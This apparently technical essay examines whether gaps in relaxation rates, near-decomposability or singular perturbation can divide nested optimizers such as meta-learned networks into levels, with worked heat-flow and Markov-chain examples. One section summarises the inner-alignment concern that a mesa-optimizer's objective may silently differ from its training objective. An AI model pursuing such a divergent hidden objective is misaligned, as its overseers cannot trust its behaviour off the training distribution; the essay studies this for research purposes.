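# Near-decomposability and singular perturbation as criteria for dividing nested optimizers into levels

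## Nested optimizers and what a criterion of levels must do

Nested optimizers are two or more optimizing processes, one of which (the outer) sets the conditions under which another (the inner) works. A trained neural network is the most familiar example. Training changes the network's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it responds to an input, in small steps over a great many examples. Many networks then adapt again, much faster, while they process a single input. A language model given a few solved examples of an unfamiliar task will often do better on the next one. Researchers call this in-context learning, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines it as learning in which the weights stay frozen and only the hidden states, the network's temporary internal values, change as it processes the prompt.

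One way to divide such a system is by speed. The weights can be treated as constants while the network processes one input, and the details of any one input hardly matter over the whole of training. If the division works, the system has levels. A level is a part that can be described by its own variables and its own law of change, with the other parts entering only as constants or summaries. The mathematics of such divisions is well developed, but people disagree about whether the resulting levels exist in the system or come from whoever describes it, and about whether they correspond to the optimizers at all.

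### Two learning processes in one network

In *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'*, Rabinowitz (2019) trained an LSTM, a network that carries a hidden state from one step to the next, on episodes of twenty steps. Each episode posed a new regression problem with a random matrix $W$, random inputs $x$, and targets $y = Wx$ plus a little noise. At every step the LSTM received the current input and the previous target, and had to predict the current target. Gradient descent was the outer optimizer, adjusting the weights over many episodes to reduce the prediction error. Rabinowitz then fixed the weights and presented new matrices. The network still learned each new matrix within the episode, through changes in its activations alone.

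It did so with roughly a thousandth of the data that an ordinary network needed to learn one such problem from scratch. That figure compares the data used by two separate networks, but dividing levels by speed would require measuring how much faster the inner process runs than the outer one in the same network.

One cannot remove a component here and label it "the inner optimizer". The same holds for RL², a reinforcement-learning method in which the weights update once every $K$ episodes while the hidden state adapts throughout. The review *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still separates an inner and an outer stage in RL², but only "theoretically", since a single recurrent network performs both. Without a physical boundary, the obvious alternative is to divide the levels by speed, and some papers define them that way. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020)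 defines the inner loop as fast learning and the outer loop as slower learning about learning. The essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes the same arrangement outside computing. Bankruptcy or death acts as a slow outer loss, tied to reality, that constrains a fast inner process, such as a firm's planning or an animal's brain, which may be badly wrong.

"Outer" and "inner" describe a relation between two processes, so a process can be outer to one and inner to another. In Rabinowitz's network, changes to the connections are the outer process. *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (2021) discusses systems in which changes to the connections belong to the inner process. There, the connections change within a lifetime by a rule modelled on the brain's synapses, and something akin to evolution tunes the rule. *Agentic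 Large Language Models* (2026) reverses the usual labels for in-context learning, treating the pretrained model as the inner loop and the examples in the prompt as guiding the outer one.

### Base optimizers and mesa-optimizers

In the alignment literature, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a space of possibilities (outputs, plans, policies) for those that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. Producing good results is not enough to meet this definition. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because the search was done by the person who designed it. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights for ones that lower the error.

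The base optimizer is the learning algorithm that produces a network. If training turns the network itself into an optimizer, the network is called a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word for "below"). Hubinger and colleagues caution that a mesa-optimizer is the network running a certain kind of algorithm, not a small agent inside it.

Base and mesa are narrower terms than outer and inner. In the meta-learning method MAML, programmers write the inner loop as ordinary gradient descent, and the outer loop adjusts the starting weights so that the inner loop learns new tasks quickly. The two loops are nested, but neither is a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues call the outer loop a meta-optimizer and the inner loop the base optimizer.

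Do trained networks really contain mesa-optimizers? The best evidence for a yes comes from small models. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained Transformers, the design behind most large language models, to predict the next item $s_{t+1}$ in artificial sequences. The outer process adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the prediction error averaged over all sequences. Their hypothesis was that the trained network runs a second optimization on each sequence as it arrives, and adjusts a temporary matrix $\Phi$ to reduce

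$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \rVert^2 .$$

$L_t$ is the error that a simple linear model would have made on the sequence so far, and the model's matrix $\Phi$ exists only in the activations. One layer of linear self-attention (a simplified form of the operation a Transformer uses to draw on earlier parts of its input) can provably carry out one step of gradient descent on $L_t$. Single-layer networks of this type, once trained, had almost exactly the weights used in the proof. The evidence for deeper networks is less direct. Decoders read the next item more and more accurately from successive layers, and prediction errors fall with the length of the input much as they would under several steps of the theoretical algorithm.

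These results all concern artificial sequences and don't show that a large language model works the same way. *When Context Sticks* (2026) treats the Transformer as a learned inner-loop optimizer but notes that other researchers explain in-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference, which means updating beliefs based on the prompt. Rabinowitz's results also fit the Bayesian explanation, since his LSTM acquired the structure of each problem in the same pattern as an ideal Bayesian learner. Hubinger and colleagues concede that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, so some of these cases may remain unsettled no matter how good the measurements are.

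### Why the division matters

Hubinger and colleagues used the terms to state a worry about objectives. The base objective is the standard by which training selects a network. The mesa-objective, which no programmer writes down, is the standard by which a mesa-optimizer selects its own outputs. The two can differ without anyone noticing during training. In their example, training rewards an agent for reaching the door of a maze, and every door happens to be red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things score equally well until someone puts them in a maze with blue doors and red furniture. Inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective.

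The inner and outer loops can also differ in other properties. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses plain trial-and-error learning in the outer loop to try to produce an inner loop that reasons about causes.

Every claim of this kind attributes one thing to the outer process and another to the inner process, so it assumes that the two can be told apart. This is easy with von Oswald's networks, because one can write $\theta$ and $\Phi$ on separate lines and match each to its objective. It is harder with a longer chain. The forum post *Alignment Problems All the Way Down* describes a hypothetical mesa-optimizer that builds another optimizer while it runs, which builds another, and so on, and the objective can drift at each step. The post numbers the levels 0, 1, 2 and 3. Its author added a note in 2023 calling the whole piece confused, and at least part of the problem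 is that numbering the levels presupposes a rule for where each one ends.

### Relaxation rates and eigenvalues

Dividing a system by speed requires a measure of speed that doesn't depend on how far the system is from equilibrium, the state in which nothing changes. The equilibrium is stable if a small push away from it dies out. In the simplest case, the distance $x$ from equilibrium obeys $dx/dt = -kx$, so it shrinks as $e^{-kt}$. Here $k$ is the relaxation rate, and $1/k$ is the relaxation time, the time it takes the distance to fall by a factor of about 2.7. A rate of 100 per second means a relaxation time of a hundredth of a second, whether the push was large or small.

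With two variables that affect each other, the rates are less easy to see. Take

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -99x + 98y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x - 2y,$$

and think of $x$ as a stand-in for the network's internal state and $y$ for a weight. (A real network has vastly more variables and its equations are not linear.) Start with $x = 0$ and $y = 1$. After 0.05 units of time $x$ has climbed to 0.93, while $y$ has only slipped to 0.94. From then on the two sink towards zero together, and at time 1 both stand at about 0.36. The fast variable caught up with the slow one before the slow one had gone anywhere much.

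We can find the rates behind this behaviour by looking for starting points from which $x$ and $y$ shrink in step, so that their ratio stays constant. These points lie along two directions. If $x = y$, the equations reduce to $dx/dt = -x$ and $dy/dt = -y$, and both variables shrink at rate 1. If $x = -98y$, both shrink at rate 100. The multipliers $-1$ and $-100$ are the eigenvalues of the system. When eigenvalues are negative real numbers, as here, the relaxation rates are their absolute values. Any other motion is a combination of the motions along these two directions.

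With $y$ held at zero, $x$ relaxes at rate 99, and with $x$ held at zero, $y$ relaxes at rate 2. When both are free to change, the rates are 100 and 1, and each belongs to a combination of $x$ and $y$. A rate gap is a large ratio between two groups of rates, with no rates in between. In this system the ratio is 100 to 1. Most smooth nonlinear systems behave approximately like linear ones near an equilibrium, so the same calculation applies there. However, a network in the middle of training may not be near an equilibrium in any useful sense.

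### Four tests

Suppose, then, that someone proposes a rule for cutting a nested system into levels, by its rate gap or in some other way. The split ought to survive a change of variables, since nobody is obliged to describe a system by $x$ and $y$. One could just as well track $y$ and the discrepancy $s = x - y$, and the example then becomes

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = -100s, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = s - y.$$

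The eigenvalues are still $-100$ and $-1$, because an invertible linear change of variables preserves them. But the large coefficient of 98 that coupled $x$ to $y$ is gone. A rule that splits a system where the coupling between variables is weak would therefore give no split for the original equations and a clean split for the new ones.

The criterion should also give the same levels whichever clock is used to measure time. In the two-variable system, measuring in minutes instead of seconds multiplies both rates by sixty and leaves their ratio unchanged. Learning systems are harder because time can just as reasonably be counted in pieces of input read, weight updates, processor steps or seconds. In von Oswald's construction, a self-attention layer takes its inner gradient step for every position in the sequence in parallel, which is a long series of events on a clock that counts positions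 but nearly a single event on one that counts processor steps. If two processes have widely separated rates on one clock and similar rates on another, anyone applying the criterion has to say which clock is right and why.

The criterion also shouldn't require anyone to pick the cut-off by hand. With rates of 1 and 100, thresholds of 5 and 50 give the same two levels. With rates of 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100, a threshold of 5 puts two rates on the slow side and a threshold of 20 puts three there, and the rates provide no basis for choosing between them. A rule is a conventional criterion if its result depends on a choice of variables, clock or cut-off that the system leaves open. Conventional criteria can be useful, but they can't support the claim that the levels exist independently of an observer's choices.

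The remaining test is whether the split falls where one optimizer ends and another begins. A rule could do well on variables, clock and cut-off but fail this test. A thermometer in a cup of cooling tea catches up in seconds while the tea cools over half an hour, but neither is an optimizer. A single optimizer can also have several rates. When Rabinowitz made one component of a regression problem fifty times weaker, the ordinary network took about nine times as long to learn it, even with only one optimizer at work, while his LSTM took 1.05 times as long. The definition from Hubinger and colleagues does not mention speed, so it allows two nested optimizers to run at the same pace.

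This section considers four views of what divides a system into levels. The first, which goes back to the economist Herbert Simon's theory of nearly decomposable systems, holds that gaps between the parts' rates of change mark real levels, which an observer discovers. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) ranks the parts of a learning system into levels by how often each one is updated. A third view holds that levels depend on the question asked, so one system may properly divide in several ways. The fourth divides optimizers by their objectives, regardless of their rates of change.

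## Near-decomposability and the case that rate gaps mark real levels

The view that levels are real starts from a thought experiment about heat. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) imagined a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, then after a few hours the cubicles within each room will be at almost the same temperature, though the rooms may still differ a lot. After several days the whole building will be at nearly one temperature.

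Simon described the heat flows with a matrix whose entry $r_{ij}$ is the rate at which heat flows from cubicle $i$ to cubicle $j$ per degree of temperature difference between them. If the cubicles are listed room by room, the large entries all fall inside square blocks along the diagonal, one for each room, and every entry outside the blocks is at most some small number $\varepsilon$. Simon called such a matrix nearly decomposable. If $\varepsilon$ were zero, the rooms would be independent systems.

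According to Simon, each block of a nearly decomposable system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run. In his example of heat flow in a building, once the temperatures of the cubicles in each room have evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to predict later temperatures.

### Two floors of two rooms

Bousquet and Slotine (2015), in *A contraction based, singular perturbation approach to near-decomposability in complex systems*, reduced the building to two floors of two rooms, which is small enough to solve by hand. Call the temperatures on one floor $a_1$ and $a_2$, and those on the other $b_1$ and $b_2$. Let heat pass between rooms on the same floor with conductance 1, and between each room and the one directly above or below it with conductance $\varepsilon$. Then

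$$\frac{da_1}{dt} = (a_2 - a_1) + \varepsilon(b_1 - a_1), \qquad \frac{da_2}{dt} = (a_1 - a_2) + \varepsilon(b_2 - a_2),$$

and the equations for $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the same with the letters swapped. As with the two-variable system earlier, the relaxation rates belong to patterns that shrink without changing shape. There are four of them:

| Pattern $(a_1, a_2, b_1, b_2)$ | Relaxation rate | Rate at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ |
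|---|---|---|
| Whole building warmer: $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ | $0$ | 0 |
| One floor warmer than the other: $(1, 1, -1, -1)$ | $2\varepsilon$ | 0.02 |
| Rooms differ, the same way on both floors: $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ | $2$ | 2 |
| Rooms differ, opposite ways on the two floors: $(1, -1, -1, 1)$ | $2 + 2\varepsilon$ | 2.02 |

One rate is zero because the outer walls let no heat through, so the total heat in the building can't change. The other three rates fall into two groups that differ by a factor of about 100. If we count time in hours, the relaxation time is half an hour for temperature differences within a floor and fifty hours for the difference between floors.

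Suppose the two rooms on the first floor start at 30 and 20 degrees and the two on the second at 12 and 10. After two hours the four rooms are at 24.8, 24.6, 11.3 and 11.3 degrees. Each floor has settled close to the average of its own starting temperatures, with little effect from the other floor. After fifty hours the floors are at 20.6 and 15.4 degrees, and after two hundred hours they are at 18.1 and 17.9.

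Now replace each floor by its average, $A = (a_1 + a_2)/2$ and $B = (b_1 + b_2)/2$. Adding the equations for the two rooms on a floor cancels the flow between them, which leaves

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \varepsilon(B - A), \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = \varepsilon(A - B).$$

These equations contain no individual room temperatures, so the floor averages form a level in the sense defined earlier. The temperature difference between the rooms on each floor forms a faster level, which the other floor hardly affects during the first few hours.

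### The Simon–Ando theorem

The mathematics behind Simon's two claims came from the previous year's *Aggregation of variables in dynamic systems* (Simon and Ando, 1961). Simon and Ando considered systems in which the matrix entries outside the diagonal blocks approach zero. They represented such a system as a set of independent subsystems, one for each block, superimposed on an aggregate system with a single variable for each subsystem. In the building, the independent subsystems are the floors with no heat flowing between them, and the aggregate system is the pair of equations for $A$ and $B$.

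Hartfiel (1996), in *Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem*, stated the result for stochastic matrices, in which the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ in one step. Imagine a person wandering between four rooms, two on each floor, with these probabilities:

$$P = \begin{bmatrix} 0.69 & 0.30 & 0.005 & 0.005 \\ 0.60 & 0.39 & 0.005 & 0.005 \\ 0.005 & 0.005 & 0.49 & 0.50 \\ 0.005 & 0.005 & 0.50 & 0.49 \end{bmatrix}$$

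The matrix $P^k$ contains the probabilities for $k$ steps. Hartfiel described how the rows within each of its diagonal blocks become identical after a fairly small number of steps, about five in this example. Someone who starts in either room 1 or room 2 is then in room 1 with probability 0.635 and in room 2 with probability 0.317, to three decimals. The starting room no longer matters, but the starting floor still does, because the person has a 95% chance of still being on it.

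The influence of the starting floor fades by only 2% per step. Over a few hundred steps, the blocks in the same column become multiples of the same matrix. The probabilities for rooms 1 and 2 end up at 0.332 and 0.168 wherever the person began. Their ratio is still about two to one, so the long-run process changes how much probability each floor has but barely changes how the rooms on a floor share it. Simon and Ando can use one variable per block because, once the shares within a block are fixed, only its total is left to track.

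The theorem concerns a limit, so it guarantees a good approximation when the links between blocks are weak enough, but it gives no threshold for a given system. The links must also be weak relative to the dynamics inside the blocks. Suppose the rooms on each floor exchange heat with a conductance of 0.02 instead of 1, and $\varepsilon$ is still 0.01. Every link between floors is still weaker than every link within one, but the rates are now 0, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06. No clear gap separates one group of rates from the rest, and the floors don't settle separately before they start to mix.

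### How far off the summaries are

Courtois (1975) showed in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* that the accuracy of the approximation depends on the largest coupling $\varepsilon$ between blocks, the blocks' indecomposability, and their conditioning. A block has low indecomposability when it nearly separates into smaller blocks, as the floors did when their internal conductance dropped to 0.02.

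Conditioning measures how sensitive a block's decay rates are to small changes in its entries. Suppose two variables both decay at rate 1, and the second affects the first with a coefficient of 100 while the first has no effect on the second. Both rates are then 1. If the first also affects the second with a coefficient of just 0.01, the rates become 0 and 2, so one of the decays stops altogether. This can't happen with heat, because heat flows equally readily in both directions, which makes the matrix symmetric and therefore well conditioned. It could happen in systems where one part strongly affects another but is only weakly affected in return.

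Courtois also derived a procedure for estimating corrections of order $\varepsilon^2$. A small change to the building shows where such corrections come from. Suppose the only connection between the floors is a stairwell joining $a_1$ to $b_1$, with conductance $2\varepsilon$ so that the total conductance between floors is unchanged. The equations for the floor averages would again give a rate of $2\varepsilon$ for the difference between floors. The true rate is

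$$1 + 2\varepsilon - \sqrt{1 + 4\varepsilon^2} \;\approx\; 2\varepsilon - 2\varepsilon^2 .$$

| $\varepsilon$ | Rate from floor averages | With the $\varepsilon^2$ correction | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.0198 | 0.0198 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.180 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.586 |

Using the averages overestimates the rate because it treats each floor as evening out instantly, when heat in the far room has to cross the floor before it reaches the stairs. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ this delay makes a 1% difference, and one temperature per floor is a very good summary. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ that summary is badly wrong, even though the links between floors are still no stronger than the links within them.

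MacKay (2011) described the general limitation in *Position Paper on "Hierarchical Aggregation of Complex Systems"*. For processes like the wandering person, one can build an aggregated process with the right long-run probabilities, but it generally won't reproduce how the original changes over time. MacKay's remedy is to work with the Laplace transform of time, which in effect gives the aggregated parts links that depend on how quickly things are changing. In the stairwell building, a slow temperature change at the stairs draws on the heat of both rooms on a floor, whereas a very quick one involves only the nearer room, so no single fixed number describes the floor exactly in both cases.

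All of this concerns linear systems, and learning systems are not linear. Fisher (1963), in *Decomposability, Near Decomposability, and Balanced Price Change under Constant Returns to Scale*, proved similar long-run results for a nonlinear model of prices that change in discrete steps. But these results concern long-run behavior, and anyone dividing a particular system into levels needs to know how weak its links must be.

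### A critical strength of coupling

Bousquet and Slotine calculated such a threshold. They mainly assume that the separate parts are contracting, meaning that two copies of a part started in different states approach each other exponentially. The building as a whole isn't contracting, since two buildings with different amounts of heat never reach the same temperatures. They therefore changed variables. The fast variables are half the temperature difference between the rooms on each floor, and the slow variable is the difference between the two floors' averages. The fast variables settle near a slow manifold, and the system then drifts along it.

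They guarantee this behaviour when the following condition holds (I omit nothing but two factors that equal 1 in their example):

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\beta_f}\left(\alpha_{f,x} + \frac{\alpha_{f,y}\,\alpha_{g,x}}{\beta_g}\right) < 1$$

Here $\beta_f$ is the rate at which the fast variables contract, and $\beta_g$ is the corresponding rate for the slow variable before $\varepsilon$ scales it down. The $\alpha$ terms limit how strongly a disturbance can be transmitted. A disturbance in the fast variables can return to them directly through the weak links ($\alpha_{f,x}$), or it can shift the slow variable ($\alpha_{g,x}$), which then affects the fast ones ($\alpha_{f,y}$). The left-hand side is the largest fraction of a disturbance that can return by both routes combined. If it is below 1, disturbances can't sustain themselves, and the fast variables end up within a distance of order $\varepsilon$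 of where the approximation puts them.

The critical value $\varepsilon_c$ is the $\varepsilon$ at which the left-hand side reaches 1. The error bound contains the factor $1/(1 - \varepsilon/\varepsilon_c)$, so it grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ approaches $\varepsilon_c$. If the fast variables start out settled, raising $\varepsilon$ from $0.1\varepsilon_c$ to $0.5\varepsilon_c$ multiplies the bound by nine, and raising it from $0.5\varepsilon_c$ to $0.9\varepsilon_c$ multiplies it by nine again.

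For their example, Bousquet and Slotine made the conductances nonlinear, with a heat flow of $x + \tfrac{1}{2}\sin x$ for a temperature difference of $x$. They also added a fault. Someone has installed an air conditioner to bring one pair of rooms on different floors to the same temperature, but has swapped the thermostats, so the machine pumps heat from the cooler room to the warmer one. The constants are then $\beta_f = 1/2$, $\beta_g = 1/4$, $\alpha_{f,x} = \sqrt{2}/4$, $\alpha_{f,y} = 3/4$ and $\alpha_{g,x} = \sqrt{2}/2$, which give

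$$\varepsilon_c = \frac{\sqrt{2}}{7} \approx 0.20 .$$

(A remark late in the paper prints the general formula upside down, which would give 4.95, but the value of $\sqrt{2}/7$ in their example agrees with the condition above.)

They then simulated the building from random starting temperatures at three coupling strengths. At half the critical value $\varepsilon_c$, it behaved as the approximation predicts. At 2.5 times $\varepsilon_c$, it had several equilibria rather than the single one predicted. At five times $\varepsilon_c$, it was often unstable. Three settings can't show exactly where the approximation fails. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the split may well hold somewhat above $\varepsilon_c$.

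The plain linear building has a critical value of $\varepsilon_c = 1$. Above that value the guarantee lapses, but the building remains stable and the floor averages still obey their own equations exactly. Below it, the condition can hold without a meaningful rate gap. At $\varepsilon = 0.9$, for example, the non-zero rates are 1.8, 2 and 3.8, which nobody would divide into a fast group and a slow one. So $\varepsilon_c$ limits when one can trust a split that somebody has already proposed. Although it comes from the system's own constants, it can't serve as the cut-off for what counts as a rate gap.

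Bousquet and Slotine suggest applying the estimate repeatedly to a cascade of nested modules and multiplying the critical values. If each step had the critical value from their example, each level would need to be about five times slower than the one below it, so the slowest of three levels would be about 25 times slower than the fastest. These ratios are small by the standards of physics.

They also corrected Simon on what "aggregate" means. Simon wrote as though one block is affected only by some overall property of another, such as its average temperature. In their analysis, each fast variable can influence the rest of the system separately, but it does so through the value it settles to (or its average over a short time), not its momentary fluctuations. For a block to affect others only as a group, the links between blocks would have to be weak and also follow a special pattern. The distinction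 hardly shows in a building, because the rooms on a floor all settle to the same temperature. In a neural network, different internal variables would generally settle to different values, so a summary of a block might need many numbers.

### Why rate gaps might be common

Simon admitted that nearly decomposable matrices are a tiny fraction of all possible matrices, but he argued that they are common in nature and gave examples from chemistry. Covalent bonds, which hold the atoms of a molecule together, have energies of around 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, compared with about 10 for hydrogen bonds and less for the van der Waals forces between molecules. If $\varepsilon$ is just below the strength of a covalent bond, the matrix of bond strengths splits into blocks that correspond to molecules.

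Frequencies follow the same order, with small, tightly bound things moving faster than the larger things they make up. Simon gives wave numbers, which are proportional to frequency, of up to $10^3$ per centimetre for the vibrations of molecules, $10^4$ and above for those associated with the electrons in atoms, and $10^{11}$ to $10^{12}$ for the surface vibrations of atomic nuclei.

The bond and frequency examples divide less clearly into levels than the building does. Ionic bonds generally fall between covalent and hydrogen bonds in strength, so the sequence of bonds has no single obvious break. The frequencies of molecular vibrations and electrons differ by a factor of ten, which is no larger than the range of frequencies within nuclear surface vibrations alone. When the gap between groups is about as wide as the spread within one, the grouping depends partly on our already knowing what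 molecules and atoms are.

Simon did offer a reason to expect breaks. Strong bonds can be used up inside a group, leaving only weak ones to connect it to anything else. The hydrogen and oxygen atoms in a water molecule use all their covalent bonds on each other, so the molecule can attach to its surroundings only through much weaker electrical forces. Similarly, gravity dominates among stars and planets because positive and negative charges cancel out within smaller bodies. Artificial neural networks have no obvious equivalent, since a unit can have strong connections to any number of other units.

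Simon also argued that evolution favours hierarchies, using a parable about two watchmakers. Each makes watches of a thousand parts, and an unfinished assembly falls to pieces if the telephone interrupts the work. Tempus builds each watch in one go. Hora builds stable sub-assemblies of about ten parts, then combines those in tens, so he loses only a little work when interrupted. Simon estimated that, with a 1% chance of an interruption for each part added, Tempus would take about four thousand times as long per watch as Hora. An exact calculation on the same assumptions gives about two thousand. Simon's point was that complex things have time to evolve only if they have stable intermediate forms, and he didn't take the number seriously as an estimate for biology.

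It isn't clear that this carries over to training. Gradient descent adjusts all of a network's weights together and doesn't lose everything when it stops halfway. Gradient descent is closer to another of Simon's examples, a faulty safe with ten dials that clicks when a dial reaches its correct setting. The clicks reduce the search from some fifty billion billion combinations to about five hundred, without any sub-assemblies. A process that gets continual feedback about its progress may have less need to build in stages.

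Simon declined to say whether we understand the world because it is hierarchical, or whether it looks hierarchical because we miss the parts that aren't. He thought the first explanation was "at least half the truth". The claim that rate gaps mark real levels therefore goes further than Simon did.

### The realist argument

One reason to go further is that an observer can find levels without being told where they are. Someone given unlabelled readings from the four thermometers in the small building, with no floor plan, could fit a linear law to them and find the rates 0, 0.02, 2 and 2.02. In the slowly decaying pattern, two thermometers share one value and the other two share its opposite, which reveals the floors. If a single stairwell connects the floors, the slow pattern becomes $(1, 1.02, -1, -1.02)$, which still clearly separates them. MacKay listed the choice of which units to group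 among the main challenges for aggregation, since a promising partition needs some rationale, and a wide gap in the rates provides one.

Fast and slow parts also affect each other differently, whatever anyone's reasons for studying them. Suppose a variable $y$ follows an input $u$ at rate $k$, so that $dy/dt = k(u - y)$, and $u$ oscillates as $\sin \omega t$. Then $y$ oscillates too, with a swing of

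$$\frac{k}{\sqrt{k^2 + \omega^2}}$$

times that of the input. A slow variable with $k = 1$ following a fast input with $\omega = 100$ moves by only 1% as much as the input does. A fast variable with $k = 100$ following a slow input with $\omega = 1$ reproduces more than 99.99% of the swing. The slow part sets conditions that the fast part experiences as nearly constant, and the fast part influences the slow one mostly through its averages. This resembles the relation between an outer optimizer and an inner one, and it is a large part of what makes rates attractive as a way of dividing the two.

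Philosophers of biology have developed the realist position in more detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Levels of Organization in Biology* describes the account of William Wimsatt, who was inspired by Simon and called levels a "deep, non-arbitrary" feature of the natural world. Wimsatt thought of levels as peaks of regularity and predictability that would appear if one could plot predictability against size, with one peak around molecules, another around organisms, and less order in between. Processes at higher levels tend to be slower, but Wimsatt considered this typical of levels rather than part of their definition. He also thought a real level should be robust, meaning that several independent methods can detect it.

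One argument for using rates to define levels is that the alternatives fail. The most familiar alternative is composition, which places the parts of a thing one level below it. The parts of a blue whale include organs and tissues, while those of a yeast cell include a membrane and a nucleus, so "one level below an organism" picks out very different things in the two cases. Composition also leaves many comparisons without an answer. In the mechanisms of a nerve cell, the sites that bind a signalling chemical and the proteins that transport it belong to different sub-mechanisms, and neither is part of the other, so they are neither at the same level nor at different ones.

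Sorting things by type doesn't divide them neatly into levels either, because whales, yeast cells and the bacteria in a whale's gut are all organisms, even though the bacteria are also parts of the whale. Size doesn't reliably separate cells from organisms, since a yeast cell is both and other cells vary greatly in size.

Rates avoid some of these difficulties because the rates of any two processes can be compared, whether or not one process is part of the other. Reproduction between organisms is slower than signalling between nerve cells, which is slower than the binding of a molecule to its receptor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites DiFrisco alongside Simon for the importance of time scale, and describes DiFrisco's process-based account of levels as close in spirit to Wimsatt's.

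One objection is that rate gaps don't match the levels biologists use. The cellular level, for instance, has no single time scale, because processes in cells run at many different speeds. Someone who thinks rate gaps mark real levels can reply that "the cellular level" is not a single level and that a cell takes part in several. This reply is consistent, but it would replace ordinary talk of levels rather than explain it.

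Ordering processes by rate is also different from dividing them into levels. Potochnik and McGill (2012), in *The Limitations of Hierarchical Organization*, recommend talking about scales instead of discrete levels, and a scale can be continuous. The realist needs gaps between rates, and we have to measure a system to find out whether it has any. Wimsatt himself expected levels to break down in many places. He described the neurophysiological, psychological and social realms as mostly "thickets", in which causes are too entangled for clean levels. Trained neural networks may be thickets too if brains are.

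### Slow parts that are not summaries

In Simon's building, the slow variables $A$ and $B$ are averages of the fast ones, so they can be computed from the four rooms alone. But the weights of a network, which are the slow variables in a nested optimizer, are separate from its hidden states and have their own update rule.

Near-decomposability also requires weak links between blocks, but a network's weights largely determine how its hidden states behave. The two-variable system used earlier to introduce eigenvalues had a similarly strong link in one direction, and it had a wide rate gap without being nearly decomposable as written. A rate gap can therefore come either from weak links between strong blocks or from one component adjusting slowly. Simon met a milder version of this problem in economics, where consumption is strongly linked to almost every industry, and he accepted that the theory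 needed modifying to accommodate it.

The Simon–Ando theorem thus doesn't cover the usual case of an outer optimizer training an inner one. Bousquet and Slotine's analysis could, because it allows the slow variables to influence the fast ones strongly, although a stronger influence generally lowers the critical $\varepsilon$. It requires the fast part to contract whenever the slow part is held fixed. For a network with frozen weights, this would mean that if two copies start with different hidden states and receive the same inputs, their hidden states converge toward each other.

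An inner learner's hidden state can't relax too quickly, because if it rapidly loses the influence of its starting value, it loses the influence of the early examples just as rapidly, and the learner can't learn from them. Rabinowitz's LSTM had to carry what it learned about each new matrix through an episode of twenty steps, so if its hidden state contracts at all, the relaxation time is probably not much shorter than the episode. Training over many thousands of episodes could still be far slower than this relaxation. But the inner process would have barely settled by the end of each episode, which is a weaker separation than in Simon's building, where the rooms on a floor reach a common temperature and stay there for days.

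## Singular perturbation and the slow manifold

Singular perturbation theory allows slow variables to influence fast ones strongly, as a network's weights influence its hidden states. It requires that the slow variables change slowly and that the fast ones settle when the slow ones are held fixed.

The standard form of such a system is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x, y, \varepsilon), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = \varepsilon\, g(x, y, \varepsilon).$$

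Here $x$ stands for the fast variables, $y$ for the slow ones, and $\varepsilon$ for a small positive number. If $f$ and $g$ are of similar size, $y$ changes about $\varepsilon$ times as fast as $x$. Jardón-Kojakhmetov and Kuehn (2019), in *A survey on the blow-up method for fast-slow systems*, give enzyme reactions as a classical example, because the enzyme's concentration reaches its final value much sooner than the other reactants' concentrations do.

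One can also time the system on a slow clock, $\tau = \varepsilon t$. The equations then become

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{dx}{d\tau} = f(x, y, \varepsilon), \qquad \frac{dy}{d\tau} = g(x, y, \varepsilon).$$

For any $\varepsilon$ above zero, both pairs of equations describe the same motion, but at $\varepsilon = 0$ they become different problems. On the fast clock, $y$ stops moving and only $x$ changes. On the slow clock, the equation for $x$ loses its derivative and becomes the algebraic condition $f(x, y, 0) = 0$, and $y$ drifts among the states that satisfy it. The perturbation is called singular because the kind of problem changes in this way. Jones points out in *Geometric Singular Perturbation Theory* that each limit leaves out part of the motion. On the fast clock, nothing moves at the states where $f = 0$, which is where the slow drift happens. On the slow clock, motion is defined only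 at those states. The theory is meant to recover both motions together when $\varepsilon$ is small but non-zero.

### The reduction in a toy nested optimizer

Two parameters are enough to show how this works. The example is this text's own illustration, not a model from the literature. An inner parameter $w$ descends the objective $\tfrac{1}{2}(w - \theta)^2$, so it moves towards whatever target $\theta$ sets. The outer objective is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w - c)^2$, which is lowest when the inner parameter ends up at $c$. Once $w$ has settled it equals $\theta$, so shifting $\theta$ shifts the settled $w$ by the same amount, and the way to lower the outer objective is to move $\theta$ against the sign of $w - c$. With the outer optimizer running at a small speed $\varepsilon$, the equations are

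$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -(w - \theta), \qquad \frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\varepsilon(w - c).$$

The reduction takes four steps:

1. Freeze the slow variable. With $\theta$ constant, the first equation has only $w$ left in it.
2. Let the fast variable settle. It approaches $w = \theta$ at rate 1.
3. Substitute the settled value into the slow equation, which gives $d\theta/dt = -\varepsilon(\theta - c)$.
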